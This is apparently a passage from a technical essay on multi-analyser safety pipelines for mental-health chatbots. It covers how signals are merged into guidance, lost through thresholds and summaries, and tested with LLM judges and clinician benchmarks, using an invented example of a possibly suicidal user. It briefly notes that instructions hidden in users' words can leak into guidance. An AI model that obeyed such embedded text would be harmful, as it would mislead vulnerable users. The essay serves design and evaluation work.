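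A system can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. AEGIS uses a single expert's verdict on each message, so its output is as consistent as that expert's, but it doesn't use the other experts' verdicts. Majority voting also avoids the problem if the analysers can be ordered, for instance from strictest to most lenient, so that on every question those that answer yes are all at one end. With an odd number of analysers, the majority then always agrees with the middle one. Analysers with different specialities will rarely fit such an order.

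List and Pettit's "priority strategy" is more practical. The group votes only on certain basic questions and derives the other answers from the results. In the example, the system would vote on whether the danger is serious and whether it is current, conclude that it is both, and tell the chatbot to ask.

Voting on the two questions separately also catches more real cases under the assumptions used earlier. If each analyser recognises that a danger is serious 90% of the time and that it is current 90% of the time, with independent errors, separate votes catch $0.972^2 = 94.5\%$ of dangers that are both serious and current. Voting on the conclusion catches 90.5%, because an analyser must answer both questions correctly to vote yes. When only one of the two conditions holds, the false-alarm rates are almost the same, at about 0.7% for separate votes and 0.6% for voting on the conclusion.

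### What a language model does without a priority order

Many systems leave conflicts to a language model. For example, the published descriptions of EmoGuard's Manager and of PsychēChat's two suggestions include no priority rule. How such a model resolves a conflict depends on the type of conflict, and most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

When analysers give different verdicts on one risk, the aggregator may side with the one it would have reached by itself. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied groups of agents that discussed moral questions before deciding. The majority view usually matched the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly. In cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts, the group's final judgement was wrong 19.2% of the time.

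The closest evidence on competing aims is an experiment in *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026). They gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. One of the eight pairs was a supportive ally and a critic who tests what people say, much like the choice between affirming the man's calm and questioning his belief. Across all pairs, the models took one side in 45% of replies, blended the two in 30%, answered from each side in turn in 23%, and refused in 2%.

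When asked directly, the models acknowledged that the roles were incompatible in 72% of cases, but they did so in only 22% of ordinary replies. Even the blended replies favoured one side 35% of the time, or 54% according to a second model that judged them. An aggregator that behaved like this would often write confident guidance for one analyser's aim without mentioning to the dialogue model that there had been another.

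The models presented the two sides of the conflict separately more often when the prompt named each role and listed its traits, and took one side more often when the prompt merged the traits without naming the roles. This is some reason to label each signal with the analyser that produced it.

When two instructions conflict, their position may determine which one a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on short software tasks with conflicting instructions. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the lines were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. At most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

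Other tests found different effects of position. In *ConInstruct* (2025), models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting constraints, but Lee and colleagues found that order made little difference overall. A developer therefore can't assume that the dialogue model will follow the first or last line of the guidance when lines conflict, and should test it with the lines in both orders.

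Putting the guidance in the system prompt does not reliably give it priority either. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, report that models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time on average. But in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), placing an instruction in the system prompt increased the weight that three of eight models gave it and decreased the weight that three others gave it.

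Models may not follow the higher-priority instruction even when the ranking is explicit. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions by priority, with lower numbers ranking higher, and told the models so. Reasoning before answering helped: among the largest Qwen model's replies that followed either instruction, the share that followed the higher-priority one rose from 76% to 95%. But if replies that followed neither count as failures, all 14 models scored below 95%, even with only two levels of priority.

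It is therefore safer to resolve conflicts in ordinary code before writing the guidance. The developer ranks the risks by urgency, and the code finds the most urgent one that has passed its threshold. The code then adds advice about other risks only if the dialogue model can follow that advice in the same reply. With the lower self-harm threshold of 0.05, the code would select the question about suicide and the advice about his medicine for the man with the tablets, and keep the discussion of poison for a later turn.

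In a fixed order, a false alarm at the top displaces correct findings below it. With a threshold as low as 0.05, the chatbot might ask a grieving user about suicide when he needed help with something else. A second check by a larger model, as in Areias and colleagues' system, would remove some of these false alarms, but it could also dismiss a real crisis.

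## What is lost when signals are shortened into advice

An aggregator can rank only the findings it receives, and the dialogue model receives only those included in the aggregator's summary. Information can disappear at both steps, but many losses are harmless.

### A limit on what guidance can contain

The limit comes from the data processing inequality, the theorem behind Tran and Kiela's argument about messages between agents. Suppose the aggregator reads the signals $s$ but not the conversation $x$. Then, whatever method it uses to write the guidance $m$,

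$$I(x; m) \leq I(x; s),$$

where $I$ has the same meaning as before. In plain words, guidance made only from the signals cannot contain more information about the conversation than the signals do. It can add general knowledge, such as a developer's rule about how to ask about suicide.

In the invented example, each analyser returns only a score. An aggregator can infer from the 0.35 that the man may be at risk of self-harm, but not that he has been giving his books away. It would need a fuller signal or the message itself to get that detail, because a larger model or a better prompt would not recover it from the score. In *AutoRAS*, the aggregator also receives the user's query.

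The dialogue model may still detect the references to the books in the conversation, but it cannot recover information missing from its input, such as something the user wrote last week.

A loss matters only if it changes which reply is right. Suppose an analyser gives each message one of four risk levels, and that 90% of messages are at none, 6% at low, 3% at moderate and 1% at high. The average information in a level is

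$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \approx 0.60 \text{ bits},$$

where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. The figure is low because the level is nearly always "none". If the aggregator reports only "flagged" for the top two levels and "not flagged" for the others, it flags 4% of messages, and the information falls to

$$-0.04 \log_2 0.04 - 0.96 \log_2 0.96 \approx 0.24 \text{ bits}.$$

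This loss is serious if moderate and high risk call for different replies, or if no risk and low risk do, and harmless otherwise. Anian, for example, has one fixed text for moderate risk and a more urgent one for high risk, and a flag alone would not show which to send. A quarter of flagged messages are high risk, so sending the milder text every time would leave those users without emergency resources. The urgent text would alarm the rest of the flagged users.

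The number of bits lost is a poor guide to how much a loss matters. Of the two merges, combining "moderate" with "high" is the one that could give a person in danger the wrong reply, but it accounts for only about 0.03 of the lost bits because flagged messages are rare. Combining "none" with "low" accounts for about 0.32 of the lost bits.

### How findings disappear

Thresholds are the most obvious cause of lost information. With a threshold of 0.50, the man's self-harm score of 0.35 becomes a "no", the same as a score of 0.01. A threshold of 0.05 would flag his score, but it would also turn 0.06 and 0.95 into the same "yes".

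Separate thresholds also discard weak signs that matter only together. Suppose that 1% of users are at risk of suicide, and that giving away possessions, stopping a medicine and becoming suddenly calm are each five times as common among them as among everyone else. These figures are invented. One sign raises the probability of risk from 1% to 4.8%. If the signs are independent within each group, all three raise it to

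$$\frac{0.01 \times 5^3}{0.01 \times 5^3 + 0.99} \approx 0.56.$$

If three analysers each received only one sign, all three would stay below 0.50 and report nothing, so an aggregator could not recover the combined probability of 0.56. Real signs overlap (stopping a medicine might itself make someone feel calmer), so the true probability would be lower than 0.56, but it could still be well above the probability based on any single sign.

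A summary can include a finding but omit how severe or uncertain it is. This can happen with AI scribes, programs that turn a medical consultation into a doctor's note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations with no real patients, which produced 565 notes. In one consultation, the clinician described sudden weight gain as a warning sign that needed urgent contact, but the note attached it to the routine follow-up. In another, the patient still had to book a heart test, but the note listed it as performed that day.

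Clinicians also record guesses as facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), reports that "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in a reference note. A "possible false belief" could likewise become a "false belief" in the guidance, and the dialogue model would then correct a belief that nobody had shown to be false.

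A summary can also drop the evidence for a finding, including who supplied it. Two of the three scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient, so a later reader would mistake the patient's account for a doctor's observation. In the invented example, the claim about poison comes from the man's brother. Guidance that says "the user believes his tablets are poisonous" leaves out the brother, so it can't prompt the useful question of why he said it.

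Finally, "not checked" can turn into "nothing found". Anian's gate, for example, treats a missing voice signal like a reassuring one, and some of the scribes' notes recorded parts of a patient's history as negative when nobody had asked about them. Missing information can also be replaced with something false. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Without a separate value for a failed check, an aggregator could write "no sign of self-harm" after the self-harm analyser has crashed.

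### GOV.UK Chat's compact code

A very short signal can be enough if it keeps the distinctions that the system acts on. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, technical documentation updated in April 2026, describes how a language model checks each draft answer from the British government's chatbot against a numbered list of guardrails on matters such as personal information, illegal advice and political rhetoric. If the answer is acceptable, the model returns "False | None". If the answer triggers guardrails 3 and 4, the model returns "True" and the numbers "3, 4", which ordinary code translates into names. A separate check for jailbreaks in the user's question returns only pass or fail.

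The numbers are enough for any decision that depends only on the category. A developer could use them to block an answer, choose a fixed text for each guardrail, rank the guardrails by urgency or count how often each one fires.

The same numbers are much less useful for repairing an answer because they do not show which sentence is at fault, how serious the problem is, or how confident the checker was. A dialogue model that received only "personal information" would have to find the information itself and might delete the wrong thing. The documentation also lists no value for a check that failed to run.

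Developers who want the reasons for a verdict can paste the prompt into a separate testing tool and ask the model to explain. But that explanation may differ from what led to the original verdict, and it comes too late to help the user.

### Two guides of the same length

For the man with the tablets, suppose each analyser also returned the words behind its score, and that no analyser had read his earlier conversations. An aggregator might write this guide:

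> The user has stopped taking his prescribed tablets because he may falsely believe they are poisonous. He feels calm. Be warm, do not argue about this, and encourage him to talk to his doctor soon.

The guide is sensible, but it leaves out the 0.35 for self-harm. The dialogue model would probably write a kind reply about his doctor and never ask about suicide. A structured record can keep that signal:

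| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Self-harm risk | 0.35, below threshold; giving books away |
| Stopped medicine | 0.70; his own statement |
| Possible false belief | 0.55; brother's claim |
| Calm mood | 0.80; "first time" |
| Not checked | Earlier conversations |
| First step | Ask about suicide |

Both versions are 34 words long, counting each score as a word. The record saves space by leaving out full sentences and the advice on tone. That advice could go in the standing instructions because it suits almost every user in distress.

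A well-written sentence could also have mentioned the books, but a fluent paragraph can omit a finding without leaving a visible gap. With a record, code can fill in the rows and refuse to send it if one is empty. The dialogue model may still take 0.35 as a sign that the risk is unimportant, so the record needs an explicit first step as well as the scores. Instructions hidden in a user's own words can pass into the guidance when a record or summary includes them, so the system should label those words as quotations.

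### Findings that arrive a turn late

A finding can be complete and correct but arrive after the reply that needed it. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, describe a therapy chatbot with a voice and an animated body, intended for use under a clinician's supervision. Its analysers look for facts about the user, psychological processes, emotions and safety risks. To avoid a pause, the system starts writing its reply while the analysers are still working. If $m_t$ contains the findings from turn $t$, then

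$$y_t = f(m_{t-1}, x_t).$$

If the man mentions his tablets in turn 4, the findings can't affect a reply until turn 5, or turn 7 with EmoGuard's three-turn interval. If he closes the app before then, they won't affect anything he reads.

The analysis takes 1.93 seconds on average, and GPT-5.2 takes 5.18 seconds to write a full reply, so running them in sequence would take about 7.1 seconds. Because the chatbot starts speaking before the reply is complete, users would notice the extra two seconds as silence before the first word. That delay seems acceptable for a message about self-harm. A developer could make the reply wait only for the safety analyser and use the other analysers' results on the next turn.

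Mind Companion has a faster route for the most serious findings. If the safety analyser detects a crisis, the system immediately ends the conversation, shows emergency numbers, and doesn't let the user continue until a clinician has reviewed the case. For active delusions, hallucinations or mania, it gives a fixed reply that talking to the AI may not be helpful at the moment. Kamber and colleagues do not explain what happens if the chatbot has already started speaking when the analyser detects the problem.

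Below these levels, the safety finding seems to disappear. The published list of what goes into the dialogue model's prompt includes facts, emotions, psychological processes and the transcript of the current session, but nothing from the safety analyser. A self-harm score of 0.35 would not reach the dialogue model in turn 5 or later.

The rules for storing facts could also leave out the detail about giving books away. The fact analyser keeps lasting patterns and significant circumstances but omits one-off activities such as watching television, and it could easily classify giving books away as one of these. The dialogue model can still read about it in the transcript until the session ends, but the next session's prompt contains only what the analysers stored.

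The system handles changes in emotion better. It keeps the emotion scores for the latest message and a running score for the session, in which the latest message has a weight of 0.6. If the session score for sadness was 0.9 and the next message scores 0.1, the new session score is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.42$. That alone would suggest moderate sadness, but together with the 0.1 it shows that the user's mood has suddenly lifted, which is worth asking about if he is also giving away his possessions.

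Kamber and colleagues did not evaluate the drawbacks of the delay, the accuracy of the analysers, or the safety check. Eleven mental health professionals rated GPT-5.2's replies above those of human therapists, but they judged each reply in isolation.

### Omissions in clinical summaries

The best evidence on how often language models omit important information comes from medicine, where clinicians can compare a summary with the record. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the notes from 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. The median length fell from about 800 words to 235. Doctors training in emergency medicine found that 47% of the summaries omitted relevant information, 42% contained invented information and 10% contained an inaccuracy. One summary left out a concern about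 a Tylenol overdose, which is close to what a safety aggregator must not omit.

Most of the errors were minor. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, omissions averaged 0.67, although two could have led to permanent harm. Longer summaries did not necessarily omit less. GPT-3.5's summaries were more than 1.5 times as long as GPT-4's, and 50% of them omitted something, though GPT-3.5 was also the weaker model.

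Both models date from 2023, but newer ones still omit things. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays. They then used a detector, trained on which sentences clinicians had included in past summaries, to find likely omissions. For each stay, two doctors reviewed the ten likeliest, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 as clinically meaningful. That average would be lower if both doctors had to agree, but it also leaves out any omissions outside the top ten. Lin and colleagues cite another evaluation of 147 chart summaries, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 inventions.

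Such counts depend heavily on the reviewer's standard. In the study of scribes, Fox and colleagues used language models as reviewers and told them to reject any suspected error that they could reasonably defend. The reviewers confirmed 618 errors, including 143 omissions, and found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. On a sample of the same material, one of the models confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A developer who reports that an aggregator omits 5% of findings should therefore also publish the reviewers' instructions.

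None of these rates applies directly to safety guidance. An aggregator with four signals has far less material to choose from than a model with a patient's record, so including everything that matters should be easier. But its output may have to be much shorter, as in *AutoRAS*, which allows 100 characters. The kinds of error probably carry over better than their rates, because both tasks require deciding what to leave out.

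### Checking for what is missing

Asking a second model whether the guidance leaves anything out is a weak remedy. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of language-model judge on notes that each had one known error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed note below its correct version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge no text to examine.

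Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary scoring judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check, in several calls | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check, in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best of these methods missed more than six in ten of the flawed notes. Checking guidance should be easier, because the signals already form a list of things to look for. A developer can ask a separate question about each one, such as whether the guidance mentions self-harm, instead of asking whether the guidance is complete. With a structured record, ordinary code can do the check. But these checks only cover findings that the analysers returned. If no analyser reported the books, the guidance could pass every check without mentioning the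 books.

### Repeated rewriting

A companion chatbot that keeps a running summary of its user may lose a finding weeks after recording it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, called context collapse. A model kept notes on what it had learned from a series of tasks in apps such as email, and rewrote them in full at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step it cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes. This is a single case from a different kind of task, but any system that replaces its whole summary could fail in the same way.

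Zhang and colleagues also warn of brevity bias, a tendency for repeated optimisation to produce short, generic instructions. They cite work on software testing in which prompts kept converging on lines such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". A safety aggregator could similarly produce "be supportive and suggest professional help", which suits nearly every distressed user but omits the man's tablets and books.

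Their remedy is to store the notes as separate items, each with its own identifier. A language model proposes new items and ordinary code adds them to the list, so changing one item leaves the rest intact. For the man, "stopped his tablets" would be one item, and a later note about his job could not displace it. The system would still need a way to remove outdated items, or it might keep asking about tablets that he started taking again months ago.

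Smaller losses also add up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested long editing tasks in 52 professional fields and found that leading models had degraded 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. The errors were sparse and severe rather than spread evenly at about 1.4% per interaction, so a developer who inspected a few updates to a user's summary could easily see nothing wrong. The damage was worse in larger documents, which is some reason to expect less of it in a short safety record.

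In Mohamed, Geng and colleagues' *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), small open models translated 150 short English texts from each of three collections into another language and back 100 times. One text was about a lorry whose load fell and wrote off a £50,000 car. After two rounds through Thai, the car was only damaged. After ten, the lorry had become a bus, and after 100, the text described a small car receiving compensation. Factual accuracy fell 2.5 to 5.4 times as fast through Thai as through French, depending on the model and the collection. Stricter prompts and less random word choice reduced the distortion.

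No chatbot is likely to translate its notes 100 times, but the loss of severity after only two rounds is relevant to a summary that a model rewrites in every session. "Stopped his tablets" could soften into "has doubts about his tablets", and the next version would start from the softer wording. A system can avoid this by going back to the stored signals each time:

$$m_k = A(s_1, \dots, s_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad m_k = A(m_{k-1}, s_k).$$

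In the second form, the aggregator cannot recover information about $s_1$ that is missing from $m_1$ unless a later signal repeats it, by the data processing inequality. In the first form, the aggregator can correct an earlier omission in the next summary, but this requires the developer to store the original findings about a user's mental health for as long as the system may need them.

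## Testing whether guidance makes replies safer

An aggregator can keep every finding through every rewrite and still leave the user no better off. A test of the whole system has to answer four separate questions:

- Did the analysers detect the risk?
- Did the guidance preserve it?
- Did the dialogue model follow the guidance?
- Was the user better off?

Detection is the easiest to measure, because a developer needs only a set of labelled messages. But a good detection score says little about the user. Let $d$ be the share of risks that the analysers detect, $k$ the share of detected risks that the guidance keeps, and $f$ the share of those that the dialogue model acts on. If replies are safe with probability $q_1$ when all three steps succeed and $q_0$ otherwise, the overall share of safe replies is

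$$S = q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,d\,k\,f.$$

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed in $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of cases. With $q_1 = 95\%$ and $q_0 = 60\%$, about 86% of replies are safe. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would add less than three points to that figure. If the dialogue model replied safely 90% of the time unaided, the whole system would add less than four points.

The formula optimistically assumes that failed guidance does no harm, but GPT-4o's notes on noisy text made replies worse in Huang and colleagues' test. A safe reply may also fail to help. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience refusals, a mental health professional warned that just giving a crisis number could make people feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". A reviewer checking for a crisis number would pass such a reply.

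### What a guardrail benchmark measures

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, from June 2026, compares current analysers only on detection. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models compared, but states that it did the analysis independently. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts. Most were real messages to a public chatbot, and 450 came from XSTest, a set that includes 250 safe prompts with alarming words.

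Artificial Analysis mainly reports an average F1 score, but it also reports recall (the share of unsafe prompts that a model catches) and specificity (the share of safe prompts that it lets through). Some models caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones. Artificial Analysis recommends prioritizing recall for clinical tools and specificity for consumer chat. A companion app is consumer chat, but some people use it in a crisis, so neither recommendation is enough to decide which measure to prioritize.

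A model could get a perfect score on this test and still be of little use for emotional support. For some of the models, Artificial Analysis wrote a policy that counts a message as a violation if it requests help with harm or contains harmful content, such as encouragement to suicide. In the invented example, the man's message about the tablets and the books does neither, so the correct label would be "safe".

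The test also did not score replies or multi-turn conversations. It counted a flagged safe prompt as an over-refusal, but with a soft gate, a developer has to read the reply to know whether the dialogue model refused.

### Five conditions that isolate the aggregator

Comparing a complete system with no system cannot show which part helped. To isolate the aggregator, a developer can give the same dialogue model five different inputs:

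| Condition | Text added to the conversation |
|---|---|
| No guidance | None |
| General advice | Standard safety advice, as long as the merged guidance and the same for every user |
| Raw signals | Every analyser's output, unmerged |
| Merged guidance | The aggregator's text |
| Wrong guidance | Text that is deliberately wrong for this user |

In the example of the man with the tablets, the dialogue model might receive general advice to be warm, take distress seriously and suggest professional help when needed. The wrong guidance might be that he is cheerful and that the model should help him clear out his flat.

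| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Merged guidance and no guidance | The effect of the whole system |
| Merged guidance and general advice | The value of findings about this particular user |
| Merged guidance and raw signals | The effect of merging |
| Wrong guidance and no guidance | The harm that bad guidance can do |

The general advice matters because a few sensible instructions may account for much of a system's benefit. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models in mental health conversations and found that therapeutic instructions helped mainly the weaker models. If a team adds an aggregator to a weak model and compares it only with the same model without guidance, the team could therefore credit the analysers with a gain that one fixed paragraph would have produced.

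Only the comparison with raw signals tests the aggregator itself, and it is unclear from EmoGuard's ablation whether Qiu and colleagues ran it. If raw signals work as well as merged guidance, the developer can drop the aggregator and avoid a model call. The test needs both harmful and harmless conversations, because an aggregator that filters out weak alarms might reduce over-refusal without preventing any more harm.

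If replies are equally safe with wrong guidance and merged guidance, the content of the guidance probably has little effect on the dialogue model. If wrong guidance makes replies much less safe, the model follows instructions closely, which makes errors by the analysers more dangerous. A developer should test wrong guidance only with simulated users.

Saved conversations are a sensible starting point because the dialogue model can answer the same message under all five conditions. Any systematic difference between the replies must then come from the added text. Measuring the outcome requires whole conversations, but these diverge after the first reply, so the analysers receive different messages from then on.

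### How many conversations a test needs

Harmful replies from good models are uncommon, so a small test will often miss a real difference. Suppose 5% of conversations are harmful without guidance and 2% with it. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations per condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0671}{0.03^2} \approx 585.$$

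Five conditions would need about 2,925 conversations, or about 585 per condition. With 200 per condition, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 37%. If the developer corrects for making four comparisons, the requirement rises to about 830 per condition.

The calculation assumes independent conversations. If each simulated user has several conversations, the correction used for EmoGuard's patients implies a limit on the effective sample size. With 100 simulated users and a correlation of 0.3 between conversations with the same user, even an unlimited number of conversations gives no more information than $100/0.3 \approx 333$ independent ones. Adding users would raise this limit. Using the same users in every condition also helps, because differences between users then largely cancel out.

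Cost is a weak reason to keep a test small. VERA-MH is a suicide-safety benchmark, and its developers estimate that testing one chatbot costs around $220 at May 2026 prices. If that covers the 200 conversations they recommend, 2,925 conversations would cost about $3,200, plus the cost of running the analysers and the aggregator.

### Current tests of whole conversations

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Most of the team works at Spring Health, a mental health company. A language model plays 100 fictional people, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. A second language model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no. It rates whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user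 to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI.

The ratings are "best practice", "suboptimal" and "high potential for harm". Needless or rigid safety questions count as suboptimal, so VERA-MH measures over-refusal as well as missed risks, but the no-risk group has only 20 conversations. A chatbot that needlessly raised suicide in 10% of harmless conversations would have a 12% chance of getting through all 20 without an error.

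Scores also depend on how the rubric defines good practice. VERA-MH treats failing to ask about an ambiguous sign of suicide as potentially very harmful. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid safety assessment questions when it suspects a crisis, so Claude could lose marks for obeying. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed on best practice. A developer should therefore look at the separate ratings before concluding that guidance has made a chatbot less safe.

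K-Bench covers a wider range of risks. Its 200 fictional patients include people at risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and 40 people with no active risk. Across the 125 configurations, scores for handling risk ranged from 52.4 to 96.1 out of 100, with Claude Fable 5 highest. Scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8 and varied little between models, but scores for exploring the risk averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Guidance that begins with a question for the user, like the ordered version for the man with the tablets, addresses the skill with the most room for improvement.

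A test of guidance should include many users who only hint at danger, because the dialogue model is likely to notice explicit statements without help. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company mpathic tested how six models responded to suicide risk in 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. The models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases.

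Some failures appear only over several turns. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users who tried to provoke unsafe replies. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, and it worsened fastest with simulated users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. Intervening early in the escalation reduced the problem, which is some reason to check every message instead of every third turn.

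The test must also include the guidance, because a benchmark that calls the language model alone leaves out the analysers and the aggregator. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots that focuses on Mexican Spanish, tests the system as deployed, including the software around the model. Developers can also connect VERA-MH to their complete system, but that benchmark covers only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or alerts to staff.

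### Checking model judges against clinicians

All these large tests depend on language models as judges. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.77 out of 1 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and a GPT-4o judge. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric much as clinicians do.

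The ratings were weaker where they matter most, which the overall figure does not show. Four different judges identified only 77% to 85% of what the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. The clinicians had similar trouble, and in their most common disagreement one rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice while another rated it as potentially very harmful.

Errors by the judge make a real difference harder to detect. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly marks 5% of the others, roughly the error rates that Bentley and colleagues report for individual ratings. True harm rates of 5% and 2% would then appear as

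$$0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 8.75\%, \qquad 0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 6.5\%.$$

The difference shrinks from 3 points to 2.25, and the number of conversations needed rises from 585 to about 2,180 per condition. Clinicians would remove many false alarms by reviewing every conversation the judge flags, but they would also need to read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many it misses.

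The K-Bench team reports a higher figure, with its judge matching the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items. It is not corrected for chance, and many items were easy. For example, the judge matched the consensus on every item about clinical judgement, but nearly every model gets full marks on those items. On the severity of suicide risk, the judge matched the consensus 77.5% of the time, though two clinicians agreed with each other only 65.7% of the time.

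Agreement was weaker still in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, where 27 clinicians rated single exchanges for concerning behaviour. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and only 0.41 with one another's. The judge matched the clinicians' ratings as well as another clinician would have, but that is a low standard when clinicians agree so little. VERA-MH's detailed questions probably explain some of its better agreement, although the studies used different measures.

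A developer who writes a new rubric has to check the judge again. *TherapyGym* (2026) provides 116 therapy dialogues with 993 expert ratings for this purpose. These can show that a judge is bad at rating therapy, but to test a judge of guidance, the developer also needs examples in which the aggregator left something out.

### DialogGuard: four ways to combine judges

Another way to improve judging is to use several judges. *DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2026) presents an open-source tool for checking chatbot replies in sensitive settings. The tool scores a reply from 0 to 2 for each of five harms: privacy violations, discriminatory behaviour, mental manipulation, psychological harm and insulting behaviour. It inspects the reply instead of the user, so it is better suited to testing guidance than to supplying the signals for it.

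Luo and Laban (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, describe four methods:

- A single language model scores the reply.
- In dual-agent correction, a second model reads the first one's score and reasons, agrees or disagrees, and gives its own score. The final score is $s = 0.7\,s_1 + 0.3\,s_2$ by default.
- In a debate, one model argues that the reply is risky and another that it is safe, for up to two rounds. A judge scores the debate five times and takes the median.
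- In majority voting, one model scores the reply 10, 20 or 40 times with some randomness.

The experiments used 200 harmful and 200 safe replies for each of the five harms. All came from human-labelled, single-turn exchanges in English. The table gives the results for psychological harm with a DeepSeek model as judge. The last column is derived from the published accuracy and recall.

| Method | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
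|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 99% | 46% |
| Dual-agent correction | 98% | 39% |
| Debate | 100% | 63% |
| Majority of 10, 20 or 40 votes | 99% | 46% |

Dual-agent correction was the best of the four here, and Luo and Laban conclude that it offers the best compromise between accuracy and robustness overall. But it wrongly flagged 39% of safe replies, which would ruin most tests of guidance, because true harm rates of 5% and 2% would appear as about 42% and 40%. The debates were worse with other models, flagging 83% of safe replies with GPT-4o-mini and 93% with Qwen-Plus. A model told to argue that a reply is risky will nearly always find something to say.

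The results were better for some of the other harms. With DeepSeek, dual-agent correction raised accuracy on insulting behaviour from the single judge's 78% to 86%. An older classifier that is not a large language model also beat the single judge, with 80.5%. A developer who needs to check for only one or two kinds of harm should test a cheap classifier before building a panel.

Twelve practitioners, including clinical psychologists and wellbeing advisors, also tried DialogGuard. They wrote instructions for a chatbot, checked the risk scores for its replies, and revised the instructions until the scores fell. One called the tool "a safety spell-check for my prompts". Each also held eight conversations with a chatbot, four with clearly raised risk, and reviewed the scores afterwards. Most would use the tool to test new prompts but make the final decision themselves.

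Practitioners in the study found the scores and explanations useful, but the study did not measure whether their revised instructions led to safer replies. Rewriting a prompt until a judge's score falls can remove a real danger, or it can produce dangerous wording that the judge misses. Practitioners could check by having a different judge, or a colleague who has not seen the scores, compare the old and new replies.

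### When the judge shares the aggregator's blind spots

In DialogGuard, a majority vote of 40 DeepSeek judgments on psychological harm was no more accurate than a single judgment. Repetition helps little when the errors come from the same model. If the aggregator and the judge in a test of guidance use the same model, they can also share errors, which can make the guidance look better than it is.

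Suppose neither the aggregator nor the judge identifies giving away books as a warning sign of suicide. The aggregator leaves it out of the guidance, the dialogue model does not ask about suicide, and the judge rates the friendly reply as safe. Once guidance has prevented the obvious failures, a larger share of the remaining ones are failures the aggregator could not detect. A judge that misses the same warning signs will be worst at catching these failures.

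An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 100 conversations, 10 are harmful without guidance and 6 are harmful with it. The judge detects 80% of the harmful conversations without guidance but only 30% of those with it, so it flags 8 and 1.8 on average. The guidance therefore appears to prevent 78% of the harm, when it actually prevents 40%.

Bentley and colleagues recommend against having a model judge itself, and suggest combining judges from several companies. Their evidence of bias in self-judging is inconclusive. The GPT-4o judge agreed with clinicians most on GPT-4o's conversations, but the clinicians also agreed with one another most on those.

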